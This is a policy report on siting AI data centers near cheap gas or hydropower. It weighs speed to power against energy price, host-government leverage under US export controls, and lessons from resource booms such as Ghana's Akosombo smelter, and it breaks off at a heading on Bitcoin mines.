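# Siting AI data centers near cheap fossil energy and what it means for AI governance

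## Data centers, energy and jurisdiction: the basic ideas

An AI data center is an industrial site that houses, powers and cools the specialized chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest sites need as much electricity as a big city, so developers look for places with plentiful energy that they can connect to quickly. They have found them in the shale basins of the United States, the Gulf monarchies and regions with large hydroelectric dams. Their choice of site matters for AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI, because no company can make or run a leading model without large numbers of these chips. The host government, meaning the one with the site on its territory, might expect some say over the technology inside, but whether it gets any depends on facts about chips, electricity and law.

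### Buildings, chips and megawatts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts nearby buildings as one AI data center if they share a hardware owner or facility operator and run hardware specialized for AI. "Nearby" usually means less than 10 km apart. The chips sit in servers, and the servers sit in racks about the size of a large refrigerator. By 2027 a single rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Much of the rest of the site supplies power to those racks and cools them. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes the usual parts: a substation, batteries and diesel generators for outages, and a cooling system that uses 10 to 30% of the electricity. The large clusters of advanced chips that train and run the most capable models are called frontier compute.

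Often one company owns a data center and another uses it. Oracle owns the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses it. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns Colossus 1, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival developer, as its user. A government that wants to regulate a data center may therefore have to deal with several firms from several countries.

People in the industry give the size of a data center in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, which measure the rate at which it draws electricity. One megawatt is enough for roughly 1,000 US households, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The IEA estimates that an ordinary data center uses 10 to 25 MW, while a large AI center can exceed 100 MW. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put one of the biggest sites, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 MW, and the 99 sites in its database at a combined 15.7 GW.

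These figures cover only "IT power", the capacity of the computing hardware. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%, which brings the 99 sites to 20.4 GW, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. The figures also describe the most a site can draw, and average use is typically 60 to 80% of that. Announced sizes may refer to future capacity. Microsoft plans 2,263 MW for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by 2028, more than any site has today. All of these numbers are estimates by outsiders. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

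Megawatts are also only a rough guide to computing power, because different chips do different amounts of work for the same electricity. The site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW, compared with 824 MW at Abilene, yet Abilene has about a quarter more computing capacity. Epoch AI measures that capacity in "H100 equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip, and counts about 1,019,000 of them in Abilene and 818,000 in New Carlisle.

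### Training a model and serving its users

Data centers do two main kinds of AI work, training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together while a model learns from huge amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips. But a popular service runs many copies at once, and by 2024 most AI computing power already went to inference.

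Users don't wait for each step of a training run, so a developer can train a model far from any city. When a model is serving users, being close to them helps somewhat because distance adds delay. Pilz and Heim found in 2023 that most data centers were near major cities for this reason, but that companies increasingly built the largest ones in remote places with more land and power.

The two kinds of work also differ in how much power a host government gains from being able to close the site. Training produces a model, a very large file that the developer can copy to another country. If the government then closes the site, it stops further work there, but the developer still has the model. A service needs working chips every day, so a closure disrupts it immediately unless the developer has spare capacity elsewhere. One site can do both kinds of work in the same week, or split its chips among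 several customers, and people outside the site can't see which work it is doing.

### Gas, water and the meter

Most of the cases below involve natural gas. Pipeline gas is gas bought from the ordinary pipeline network. Associated gas comes up with oil, whether or not the oil company wants it, and is often cheap because there are too few pipelines to carry it away. A data center beside the oil field can use gas that would otherwise have few buyers.

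Although hydropower, or electricity from falling or flowing water, is not a fossil fuel, this report includes it as a comparison with gas. Hydropower regions also attract data centers with cheap energy that is tied to one place, so they help show which effects come from the fuel and which come from hosting any very large electricity customer.

A data center can draw electricity from the public grid, if the local utility has spare capacity or builds more. It can also use behind-the-meter power, which comes from generators at the site itself, on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Some sites do both. Pilz and Heim reported in 2023 that a shortage of grid capacity was limiting growth in several regions. A developer with its own gas turbines may not have to wait for the grid, which can shorten the time to power, the period from a project's approval to chips running on site. On-site generation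 can also change which public bodies have a say, since utility regulators mainly oversee the grid and environmental agencies' responsibilities include turbine exhaust.

### Why governance researchers care about compute

Researchers use "compute" to mean computing power. AI development needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that compute is the easiest of these to govern.

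Large compute clusters can be detected because they need a building the size of several football fields, a heavy power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI finds such sites through news and company announcements, then estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, without any legal power to demand information. However, a developer could put a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image doesn't show which models run in a building. A government needs reports from the operator to learn that, which raises customer privacy problems.

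Computing power is excludable: whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Ideas are much harder to restrict. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Officials can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up how fast each one is, so a law can set a threshold and a regulator can check whether a data center exceeds it.

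Few companies supply advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of them and depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs, the main type of AI chip.

The argument is good within limits, but it does not apply equally to every government. A host government can see the data center and, as a last resort, cut it off. But the concentration of suppliers helps the governments with authority over those suppliers, above all the United States, and few hosts have that authority. Some of the advantages may also fade. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms could reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, and that developers might learn to spread training across many smaller sites, which would be harder to find.

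### Three legal routes to the same building

Jurisdiction is legal authority over people, property or conduct. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* distinguishes the authority to make law for someone from the authority to compel obedience, usually through police. The distinction matters for data centers because a government may have the authority to regulate one abroad but no way to send police there to enforce its rules.

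The most familiar basis for jurisdiction is territory. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, so the host government can make rules for any data center there.

The second route is nationality, since a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. The government of the country where an operator or AI developer has its headquarters, its home government, can therefore give orders about a data center in another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 775 data center projects outside the United States, suggests that operators could keep records for their home governments, check developers' promises about compute and enforce rules. The United States and China already legally require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored.

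The third route is supply. An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item abroad, and the United States requires one for many sales of advanced AI chips. This route relies less on general legal principle than on the fact that American companies design most of the chips and buyers want to be able to get more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs the licensing system, considers the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a seller needs a license if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, even when the customer itself is somewhere else. License conditions can also cover how the buyer runs its site. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chips for China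 requires buyers to screen remote users.

In November 2026 BIS went further, with a rule covering chips that companies use over the internet without owning them. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop customers from getting around the shipping restrictions through data centers in third countries. A seller now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the details. The threshold works out to roughly 760 H100 chips, a tiny part of a large site. The requirement also applies after delivery, so an operator that takes on a new customer may need a license for chips it already has. The rule also formally rescinded most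 of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that the government had never enforced.

Export controls can apply to models as well as chips. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, July 1, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted controls on two of Anthropic's models and had never explained them. Such controls act on the developer, so the location of its data centers makes little difference.

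An invented case shows how the three routes combine. A French cloud company runs a data center in Veldia, an imaginary country with cheap gas, and fills it with Nvidia chips. Veldia can set the terms of the building permit, inspect the turbines and, as a last resort, send police to close the site. France can order the company to keep records on its customers. The United States can refuse a license for the next shipment of chips. A Chinese developer then asks to rent half the site. Veldia's ministers want the money and French law allows the deal, but the company needs an American license before it can accept, even though the chips arrived a year ago and no American works in the building. If the operator were also American, the United States would have jurisdiction through two of the three routes.

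Suppose instead that France demands the customer records and Veldia forbids the company to hand them over. Customary international law has no rule for deciding which state's claim takes priority. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is different from control. Which government prevails depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states.

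### Leverage, oversight capacity and local benefit

One of three questions about every place that hosts these sites is whether hosting gives its government leverage, the ability to change what a developer or another state does by granting, attaching conditions to, or withdrawing something the government controls. Land, permits, gas and electricity are likely sources. How much leverage they provide depends on how easily the developer could go elsewhere.

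A government has oversight capacity if it has the legal authority, information, staff and independence to check a facility and enforce rules on it. A government can have leverage without oversight capacity. Veldia, for example, might be able to shut down its data center but employ nobody who can tell whether it is training a model or running a chatbot. Independence is part of the definition because a government that owns a share of a project, or badly wants the next one, has a reason not to inspect it closely.

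The last question is whether local people gain. The benefits are jobs and tax revenue, and the drawbacks are any taxes the government has agreed to waive, higher electricity bills, and noise and exhaust from turbines. The answer may differ for a national treasury and for the families who live next to the site.

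## Whether data centers follow cheap energy or fast power

Developers seem to build AI data centers in gas country more because they can get power quickly there than because energy is cheap, which is the usual explanation. Their choices of equipment and the costs they accept suggest that they will pay extra for electricity if it comes soon. A host government's bargaining power may therefore come more from granting permits quickly than from its fuel.

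### How much gas power developers plan

The largest count of these projects comes from Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy infrastructure. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) put US gas power in development at 378 GW in August, up from 252 GW in January. Half of it, 189 GW, would directly power data centers. Texas has 122 GW in development, more than any country outside the US, and 77 GW of that is for data centers.

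Two other counts are lower. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 59 US data centers that plan to use behind-the-meter power, totaling about 90 GW. Thomas runs Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects through permits, company filings and satellite images. The research firm BloombergNEF found 115 projects worldwide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

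| Count | What it covers | All planned capacity | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martos, August 2026 | US gas plants mainly for data centers | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | Not included |
| Thomas, mid-2026 | US data centers with behind-the-meter power | About 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2 GW |
| Bloomberg Law, March 2026 | On-site gas at data centers worldwide | About 114 GW | About 7.5 GW | 2 GW |

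The totals differ partly because of definitions. Martos includes any plant whose main customers are data centers, even if it isn't behind the meter, while Thomas includes only data centers that generate their own power. BloombergNEF's count is global, but it was made five months before Martos's, and the market nearly doubled in half a year. Almost 90% of BloombergNEF's projects are in the United States. If its capacity is split the same way, the US share is about 100 GW, close to Thomas's total.

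Thomas counts 1.1 GW as under construction, based on work on the power plant itself. The figure is about 7.8 GW if any building work on the data center site counts.

Most of the planned capacity may never be built. More than half of the data center projects in Martos's count have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start year. Thomas estimated in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation, and expected 20 to 25% to do so this time. At that rate, 76 to 95 GW of the 378 GW would still be built.

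The 2 GW already running is small compared with the 20.4 GW that the 99 large AI sites in Epoch AI's data can draw, so most of today's capacity probably still relies on the grid. Three-quarters of it is at the two Colossus sites in and around Memphis, which is not a gas-producing region. The developer used on-site gas power there because it didn't want to wait for the utility.

### The price of a year's delay

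Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, have tried to estimate what speed is worth. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the same 100 MW data center in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

The cost estimate for each country covers chips, buildings, cooling and on-site generators, as well as electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. The revenue estimate assumes that the owner rents out each chip 70% of the time, for $10 an hour at first and less as better chips appear. The owner buys new chips every four years. The calculation covers twelve years of operation plus the business's estimated value after that.

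Because money that arrives later is worth less today, the researchers reduced future income and costs by about 6% for each year of waiting. They set this discount rate near the real cost of capital for big technology companies. This gives a US site a life cycle value of roughly $10 billion. They also averaged across two ways of getting power, one where the developer runs small gas turbines or engines until a grid connection is ready and one where it waits for the grid.

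They then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change to a 100 MW US data center | Life cycle value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Turbine price doubles (on-site gas only) | $168 million |
| Gas price doubles (on-site gas only) | $20 million |

A year's delay therefore costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's value. This is much less than a year's revenue because, in the model, a delay mostly postpones revenue rather than eliminating it. At a 6% discount rate, moving a $10 billion project back one year lowers its value by about $570 million, so discounting alone can explain nearly all of the loss.

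An estimate of the cost of delay based on a discount rate may be too low for a company racing its rivals, because it leaves out the customers lost to them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer with more chips this year can build better models and win customers who would otherwise go elsewhere.

The paper's claim that time "swamps every other factor" is overstated. In its own results, doubling the electricity price costs more than a six-month delay, and prices can differ even more than that between countries. Industrial electricity in Britain costs about three times as much as in the United States. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators that could save an eligible site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as a year's delay would cost it. Speed is the biggest factor in the model that a government can affect, but a large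 enough difference in tax or electricity prices could outweigh it.

The result for gas is the most relevant to shale basins. Doubling the price of gas costs only $20 million, a small fraction of the cost of a year's delay. But the model assumes that the site burns gas only until it gets a grid connection. The price of gas would matter far more to a data center that generated its own power for decades.

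### Build times and rankings

The model's rankings closely follow its estimates of time to power:

| Country | Months from project approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The US figure has the best evidence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied 20 large US projects in Epoch AI's database and found that sites relying mainly on behind-the-meter power took an average of 13 months to start operating, compared with 25 for sites relying on the grid. They raised these estimates to 18 and 30 months, partly because grid queues had grown and partly because the database might overrepresent unusually fast projects. The two adjusted estimates average 24 months.

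The estimates for other countries are less certain. The UAE estimate depends largely on Epoch AI's forecast for a single campus, and the estimate for India's grid relies mainly on two projects. The figures also leave out early site selection and permitting, so a government that takes years to issue the first permits could look faster than it is.

The UAE ranks first, with a life cycle value 3.5% above that of the second-ranked United States. Germany ranks last. Small changes in timing alter the order. If US projects took nine months less, the United States would rank first, and if they took a year more, it would rank fifth. The baseline excludes the 2026 war with Iran, which would lower the UAE's rank if it caused long delays.

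Customers' demand for compute matters more than any of these factors. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the project's value, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant information private, and they trust the broad pattern more than any one number.

### What half-price electricity is worth

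A simple calculation shows why developers don't shop for the lowest electricity price. A 100 MW data center running at full power all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), which would cost about $53 million at an illustrative price of $60 per MWh. If a host government offered electricity at half that price, the developer would save about $26 million a year.

Thomas estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year. At $11 million, the 100 MW site earns $1.1 billion a year, or about $3 million a day. A year of half-price electricity therefore saves the developer about as much as the site earns in nine days.

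The Carnegie researchers estimate that a new 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $24 million per megawatt a year, which is about twice Thomas's figure. At that rate, the saving equals only four days of revenue. Thomas's figure may be closer to what large customers pay, since it matches a recent deal. Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing capacity, or $11.6 million per megawatt a year. The Carnegie figure is based on advertised hourly rents, and customers who sign long contracts usually pay less.

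The nine-day figure understates the value of cheap electricity because the saving recurs every year. Over twelve years it totals about $315 million before discounting, or three and a half months of revenue. Every dollar saved on electricity also adds a dollar to pre-tax profit, while revenue has to cover costs first.

By the Carnegie model's figures, halving the price of electricity would justify a delay of roughly four months, but developers often wait years for a grid connection. In the model, a 50% rise in the US electricity price costs $221 million over the project's life, so a 50% cut should save about the same. A three-month delay costs $178 million and a six-month delay costs $353 million.

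### Why gas regions still attract data centers

Many developers choose gas-producing states, even though a low energy price justifies little delay. Thomas found that five states have 83% of the planned behind-the-meter capacity, with Texas far ahead. He points to nearby gas production and to rules that let developers build quickly.

Having gas nearby saves time as well as money. A developer close to existing wells and pipelines is less likely to have to wait for a long new pipeline to be planned, permitted and built. By building its own power plant, it can also avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can take seven years in northern Virginia, the largest data center market. In Texas, large customers waiting to connect had requested 63 GW by the end of 2024 and about 226 GW by November 2025.

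State rules also affect where developers build. Wyoming has no corporate income tax, but large industrial projects there can face an 18-month state review, which some developers avoid by building in existing industrial parks.

Texas has gas, open land and permissive rules, so a map of projects can't show which of these developers value most. The equipment they choose is better evidence. A company that wanted the cheapest electricity from gas would normally build a combined-cycle plant, which uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam and generate more power from the same fuel. But developers plan to use the heavy-duty turbines that utilities usually buy for such plants in only one of the projects Thomas reviewed. For the others, they plan to use truck-mounted generators, small turbines derived from jet engines, fuel cells, or reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a car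 engine.

Martos found the same pattern in a larger set of projects. Engines and simple turbines make up nearly half of the gas capacity that developers propose for US data centers, compared with 17% for other gas projects worldwide. Engine capacity for data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW. These machines burn more gas per unit of electricity, but manufacturers can deliver them sooner.

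The data center developer Crusoe ordered $1.25 billion worth of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. Crusoe had already bought all the ordinary turbines it could get, and its customers had chips they could not yet power.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that on-site power also costs more than grid power in most markets. A developer that builds its own plant in a gas basin may therefore pay more for electricity than it would on the grid, if the grid had room for it. That choice is hard to explain if cheap energy is the main attraction.

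### The shortage of turbines

Gas is easier to get than the turbines to burn it. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, control about 80% of the market for the largest and most efficient turbines. GE Vernova reported that its gas turbine orders and reservations grew from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the total had reached 116 GW by July 2026 and that the company was taking reservations for 2031. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reported in August that a Siemens Energy customer could expect to wait three years or more.

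The shortage has also raised prices. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) in the Russian trade publication ServerNews. Developers have good reason to pay the higher price, because in the Carnegie model a 50% increase in turbine prices would cost a site that starts with on-site gas about $84 million, less than half the cost of a three-month delay.

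Manufacturers are responding to the shortage, and Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). But the shortage may not end soon, because Siemens Energy executives think high demand could last through 2035, Penrod reported in November (2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

Turbine supply limits what a gas-rich government can offer. Texas can approve a power plant quickly, but it can't supply the turbines. Countries with gas but less money may have more trouble getting them. *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports an IEA finding that demand from data centers, mainly in the United States, is reducing the number of turbines available soon elsewhere.

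### On-site gas as a bridge

Many operators call on-site gas a bridge because they plan to use it until the grid can supply them. It can get a site running a year or more sooner, but a private power plant is expensive to run. The operator needs spare generators in case some fail, and often batteries, because an AI training run's electricity use can jump faster than a gas generator can respond. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that on-site gas works well for sites of a few hundred megawatts but becomes difficult at several gigawatts, where contractors have little experience. The exhaust can also provoke local opposition and make permits harder to get.

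Utility Dive reported a similar view from Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive. He said that mobile gas generators and fuel cells cost more per megawatt and more to fuel, and that these small units could eventually serve as backup power. His company has an interest in this view because it sells the large turbines that would replace them, but some customers' plans are consistent with it. Meta, for example, will run a data center in El Paso entirely on its own gas generators for five years, after which the local utility is likely to seek approval to connect the generators to its network.

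Bridge power suits training better than inference, because after a power failure the developer can restart a training run from a saved copy of the unfinished model.

For the host, a bridge means that a developer can avoid the utility and its regulators at first but may need them later. Not every developer plans to connect to the grid. Joule Capital Partners wants to build a 12 GW campus in Utah that would generate all of its own power. If it succeeds, gas prices will affect its costs for as long as it operates.

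### When price would matter more

Fast power is valuable partly because compute is so profitable today. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a 100 MW site's revenue could fall from nearly $200 million a month to tens of millions before the owner replaces its chips. At $25 million a month, the $53 million electricity bill in the example above would take about 18% of revenue, compared with 5% at Thomas's rate. Halving the price of electricity would then save about a month's revenue every year, instead of nine days' worth. With thinner margins, an operator might well move for cheaper power or shut down older chips where electricity is expensive.

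Price would also matter more if waiting times became similar everywhere. Shorter grid queues or a larger supply of turbines would remove much of the advantage of places that can now provide power quickly, and developers could then choose sites on cost. A region with cheap gas would still have an advantage, but one that had attracted developers mainly with quick permits might lose its appeal.

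## What earlier energy booms did for the places that hosted them

Energy booms have made some places richer and left others worse off, and economists have argued for decades about why. The best evidence is on oil and gas, and it suggests that the outcome depends largely on how well a place is governed and who gets the income. A data center buys energy instead of selling it, and most of the money it earns goes to owners elsewhere. Aluminum smelters and Bitcoin mines, which also moved to cheap power, may therefore be better guides than oil fields to what a host can expect.

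### How a boom can do harm

A resource rent is income from a natural resource beyond the cost of bringing it to market. If a barrel of oil costs $20 to produce and deliver and sells for $70, the rent is $50. The resource curse is the hypothesis that dependence on such rents tends to harm growth, institutions or democracy. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen.

An energy boom can put pressure on a country's other industries. When a country starts exporting a lot of gas, foreign demand for its currency raises the currency's value, which makes its other exports more expensive abroad. People also spend the income from gas on things the country can't import, such as housing and restaurant meals, and the businesses that supply them bid workers away from factories. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the effects of the Netherlands' gas discoveries. *Natural Resource Abundance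 and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner, 1997) points out that a smaller manufacturing sector slows growth only if factories bring some wider benefit that other businesses don't, such as skills that spread from firm to firm.

Natural resource prices also swing more than most. A government that commits to new spending in a good year may have to cut it in a bad one, and companies put off investing when they can't predict demand.

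Two more mechanisms are political. Rulers with plenty of oil money can keep taxes low and pay off supporters, so citizens have less reason to demand a say in government and less power to get one. And because whoever controls the rents gets rich, ambitious people may spend their time lobbying, bribing or fighting for a share instead of running businesses.

### Slower growth, and for whom

Sachs and Warner compared countries' growth between 1970 and 1990 with the share of their 1970 GDP that came from exports of farm products, minerals and fuels. They used regressions, which estimate how two things vary together while holding others constant. In their first regression, countries with a resource share 16 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between countries) grew 1.51 percentage points less per year. Their lowest estimate was 0.62 points. Over twenty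 years, growth gaps of 0.62 to 1.51 points would leave a country's income between 12 and 26% below what it would otherwise have been.

The relationship held after controlling for trade policy, investment, the rule of law and changes in export prices, and it was almost the same without the oil exporters. But the sample leaves out eight slow-growing oil economies for lack of data, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, so the estimate doesn't directly cover the Gulf monarchies.

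An average like this can also hide large differences. Nigeria and Venezuela did badly, while Botswana, with about 40% of its GDP from diamonds, grew faster than any other country after 1965. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, explain the difference with a model in which each entrepreneur chooses between running a business and grabbing resource rents. They measure institutions by a number, λ, which is the rent a producer receives divided by the rent a grabber receives. If λ is 0, the grabbers take everything. If it is 1, grabbing brings no advantage, so nobody gives up a profitable business to do it. Everyone chooses production as long as λ is at least

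λ* = R / (R + P)

where R is the total resource rent and P is the total profit from production when every entrepreneur produces.

With rents of 30 and production profits of 70, λ must be at least 0.30. If a boom doubles the rents to 60, the threshold rises to 0.46. A country's institutions can therefore become too weak during a boom even if they haven't gotten worse. Below the threshold, extra rent lowers national income in the model. Each entrepreneur who switches from producing to grabbing also leaves the remaining businesses with fewer customers, which lowers their profits and leads more of them to switch.

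Mehlum and his coauthors tested this idea on 87 countries, using growth from 1965 to 1990 and an index of institutional quality that runs from 0 to 1. The index averages ratings for corruption, the bureaucracy, the rule of law and the risk that a government will seize property or break contracts. They estimated that the effect of the resource share on growth was −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality. For a country at 0.5 on the index, a resource share 10 percentage points higher went with annual growth about 0.66 percentage points lower, and the estimated effect reached zero at about 0.93.

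Only 15 of the 87 countries scored that high, but they included the United States, Canada and Norway, all of which now host large data centers. The cutoff isn't precise, though. When Mehlum and colleagues excluded African countries, the protective effect of institutions shrank and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Abundance and dependence

A country's resource exports can be high relative to GDP because it produces a lot of oil or because the rest of its economy is small. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) notes that the United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria but was rich enough to use it at home. A measure based on exports therefore makes Nigeria look richer in oil.

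Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008), in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, separated a country's dependence on resources from its resource abundance, meaning the value of what is in the ground. They used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate the part of a cause that the outcome could not have produced. They found that dependence had no effect on growth, while abundance helped both growth and institutions. On this account, bad policy discourages investment in other industries, which leaves the country dependent on its mines and wells.

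Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, challenged this finding because of how the World Bank had estimated underground wealth. The Bank lacked reliable figures for many deposits, so it often assumed that a resource would last another twenty years and valued it at 18.3 times current rents. Current rents depend partly on how well an economy is doing, so these estimates could not cleanly show that resources cause growth. When Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke repeated the analysis with separate data on reserves, they found no evidence of either a resource curse or a resource blessing.

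A companion paper, *Volatility and the natural resource curse*, finds that resources raise growth directly but also make it more volatile, and that the harm from volatility outweighs the gain. This harm was smaller in countries with well-developed banks and financial markets, which help businesses get through bad years.

*Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) pooled 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% of the papers on the question found that resources harm growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found a benefit. After adjusting for differences in method and for journals' tendency to publish striking results, it found weak overall support for a resource curse. So there is little reason to expect a resource boom to slow growth in every country that has one. There is a better case for worrying about weak institutions and unstable income.

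### Oil and democracy

The political evidence is stronger, but it applies mainly to oil and gas, and even there it is disputed. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own pasts, so that they would not mistake a lasting feature of a country for an effect of its resources. They found no sign that resource income made countries less democratic.

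Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and agreed with them about the period before the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies kept most of the rents from oil produced outside the West. Host governments then nationalized the industry or forced better terms on the companies. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

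After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 of oil per person. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic in this period, but much less so than other countries. Comparing oil states only with their own pasts missed this difference and made oil look harmless.

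The estimated effect of oil income on democracy depends on when one thinks it began. If it began in 1980, Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the estimate is 4.7 points. They acknowledge that they can't prove nationalization was the cause, because there are no good data on when governments took control.

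Still, Ross describes a review of 246 estimates from 29 studies that also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. He concludes that petroleum helps existing authoritarian governments survive. If the explanation is right, the effect depends on the government receiving the money, so an oil field whose profits go to a foreign company should do much less to keep a ruler in office.

### Oil and gas counties in the United States

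Studies within the United States can show what a boom does to local wages and industries. They can't test every part of the resource curse, because US counties share a currency and most of their laws.

Energy booms have generally helped local economies. Allcott and Keniston (2018), in *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?*, combined data on oil and gas deposits with census records from individual factories. Local wages rose during booms, and manufacturing grew overall because many plants supplied the oil industry or sold to local customers. Factories that sold to distant customers shrank, as the theory of Dutch disease predicts, but their productivity didn't fall. From 1969 to 2014, a county with one standard deviation more oil and gas had real wages about 1% higher, a small gain.

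James Feyrer, Erin Mansur and Bruce Sacerdote traced where the money from fracking went in their 2017 paper *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks*. Each $1 million of new oil and gas production brought the producing county $80,000 in wages and $132,000 in royalties and business income. Within 100 miles, the figures were $257,000 and $286,000. About a fifth of the value stayed in the county and just over half in the region. Royalties and business income made up more than half of the county's gain, and much of that money went to people who owned the land, the minerals or a local firm.

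The gains don't always last. *The Economic Aftermath of Resource Booms* (2016), by Grant Jacobsen and Dominic Parker, examines counties in the western United States that boomed when oil prices rose in the 1970s and went bust in the 1980s. It found that incomes and employment rose sharply at first. After the bust, income per person fell below its estimated level without the boom, and unemployment payments stayed high for years.

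This is consistent with Allcott and Keniston, who averaged over several booms and busts. A county can do slightly better than its neighbors over 45 years and still have a terrible decade, which matters to someone who bought a house at the peak. Clay and Portnykh's *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Resources on Economic Outcomes*, which covers US states from 1936 to 2015, found that oil and gas, coal and farmland had different short-run effects, and that these effects varied over time.

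### An aluminum smelter in Ghana

Making aluminum takes so much electricity that companies have long shipped the raw material to wherever power is cheap. In the 1960s Ghana built the Akosombo dam on the Volta River. Kwame Nkrumah, the country's first president, hoped the dam would industrialize Ghana. Its lenders wanted a large customer with a long contract. Two American companies, Kaiser Aluminum and Reynolds Metals, agreed to build a smelter in the port of Tema if they could buy the electricity at a very low price for decades.

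The smelter opened in 1967 and used most of the dam's output in its early years. Nkrumah had hoped for a complete aluminum industry based on Ghana's own bauxite, or aluminum ore. Instead, the smelter imported alumina, a refined form of the ore, and exported the metal. Ghana got a dam, a reliable buyer for its power and some industrial jobs, but few new industries grew up around the plant. The lake behind the dam also forced about 80,000 people to move.

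A severe drought in the early 1980s made the contract's drawbacks more obvious, because there was no longer enough water to supply everyone. The government demanded new terms, and in 1985 the company agreed to pay several times the old price. Obsolescing bargains often work this way, since an investor who has already built a smelter can't easily threaten to build it elsewhere.

A data center in a poor country with cheap hydropower could look much like this. The most valuable inputs would arrive by ship, the product would leave by cable, and the host's share would depend mainly on the price in the power contract. Ghana would have done better to set a price that rose with the value of electricity, or to keep the right to take back some power in a dry year.

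### Bitcoin mines

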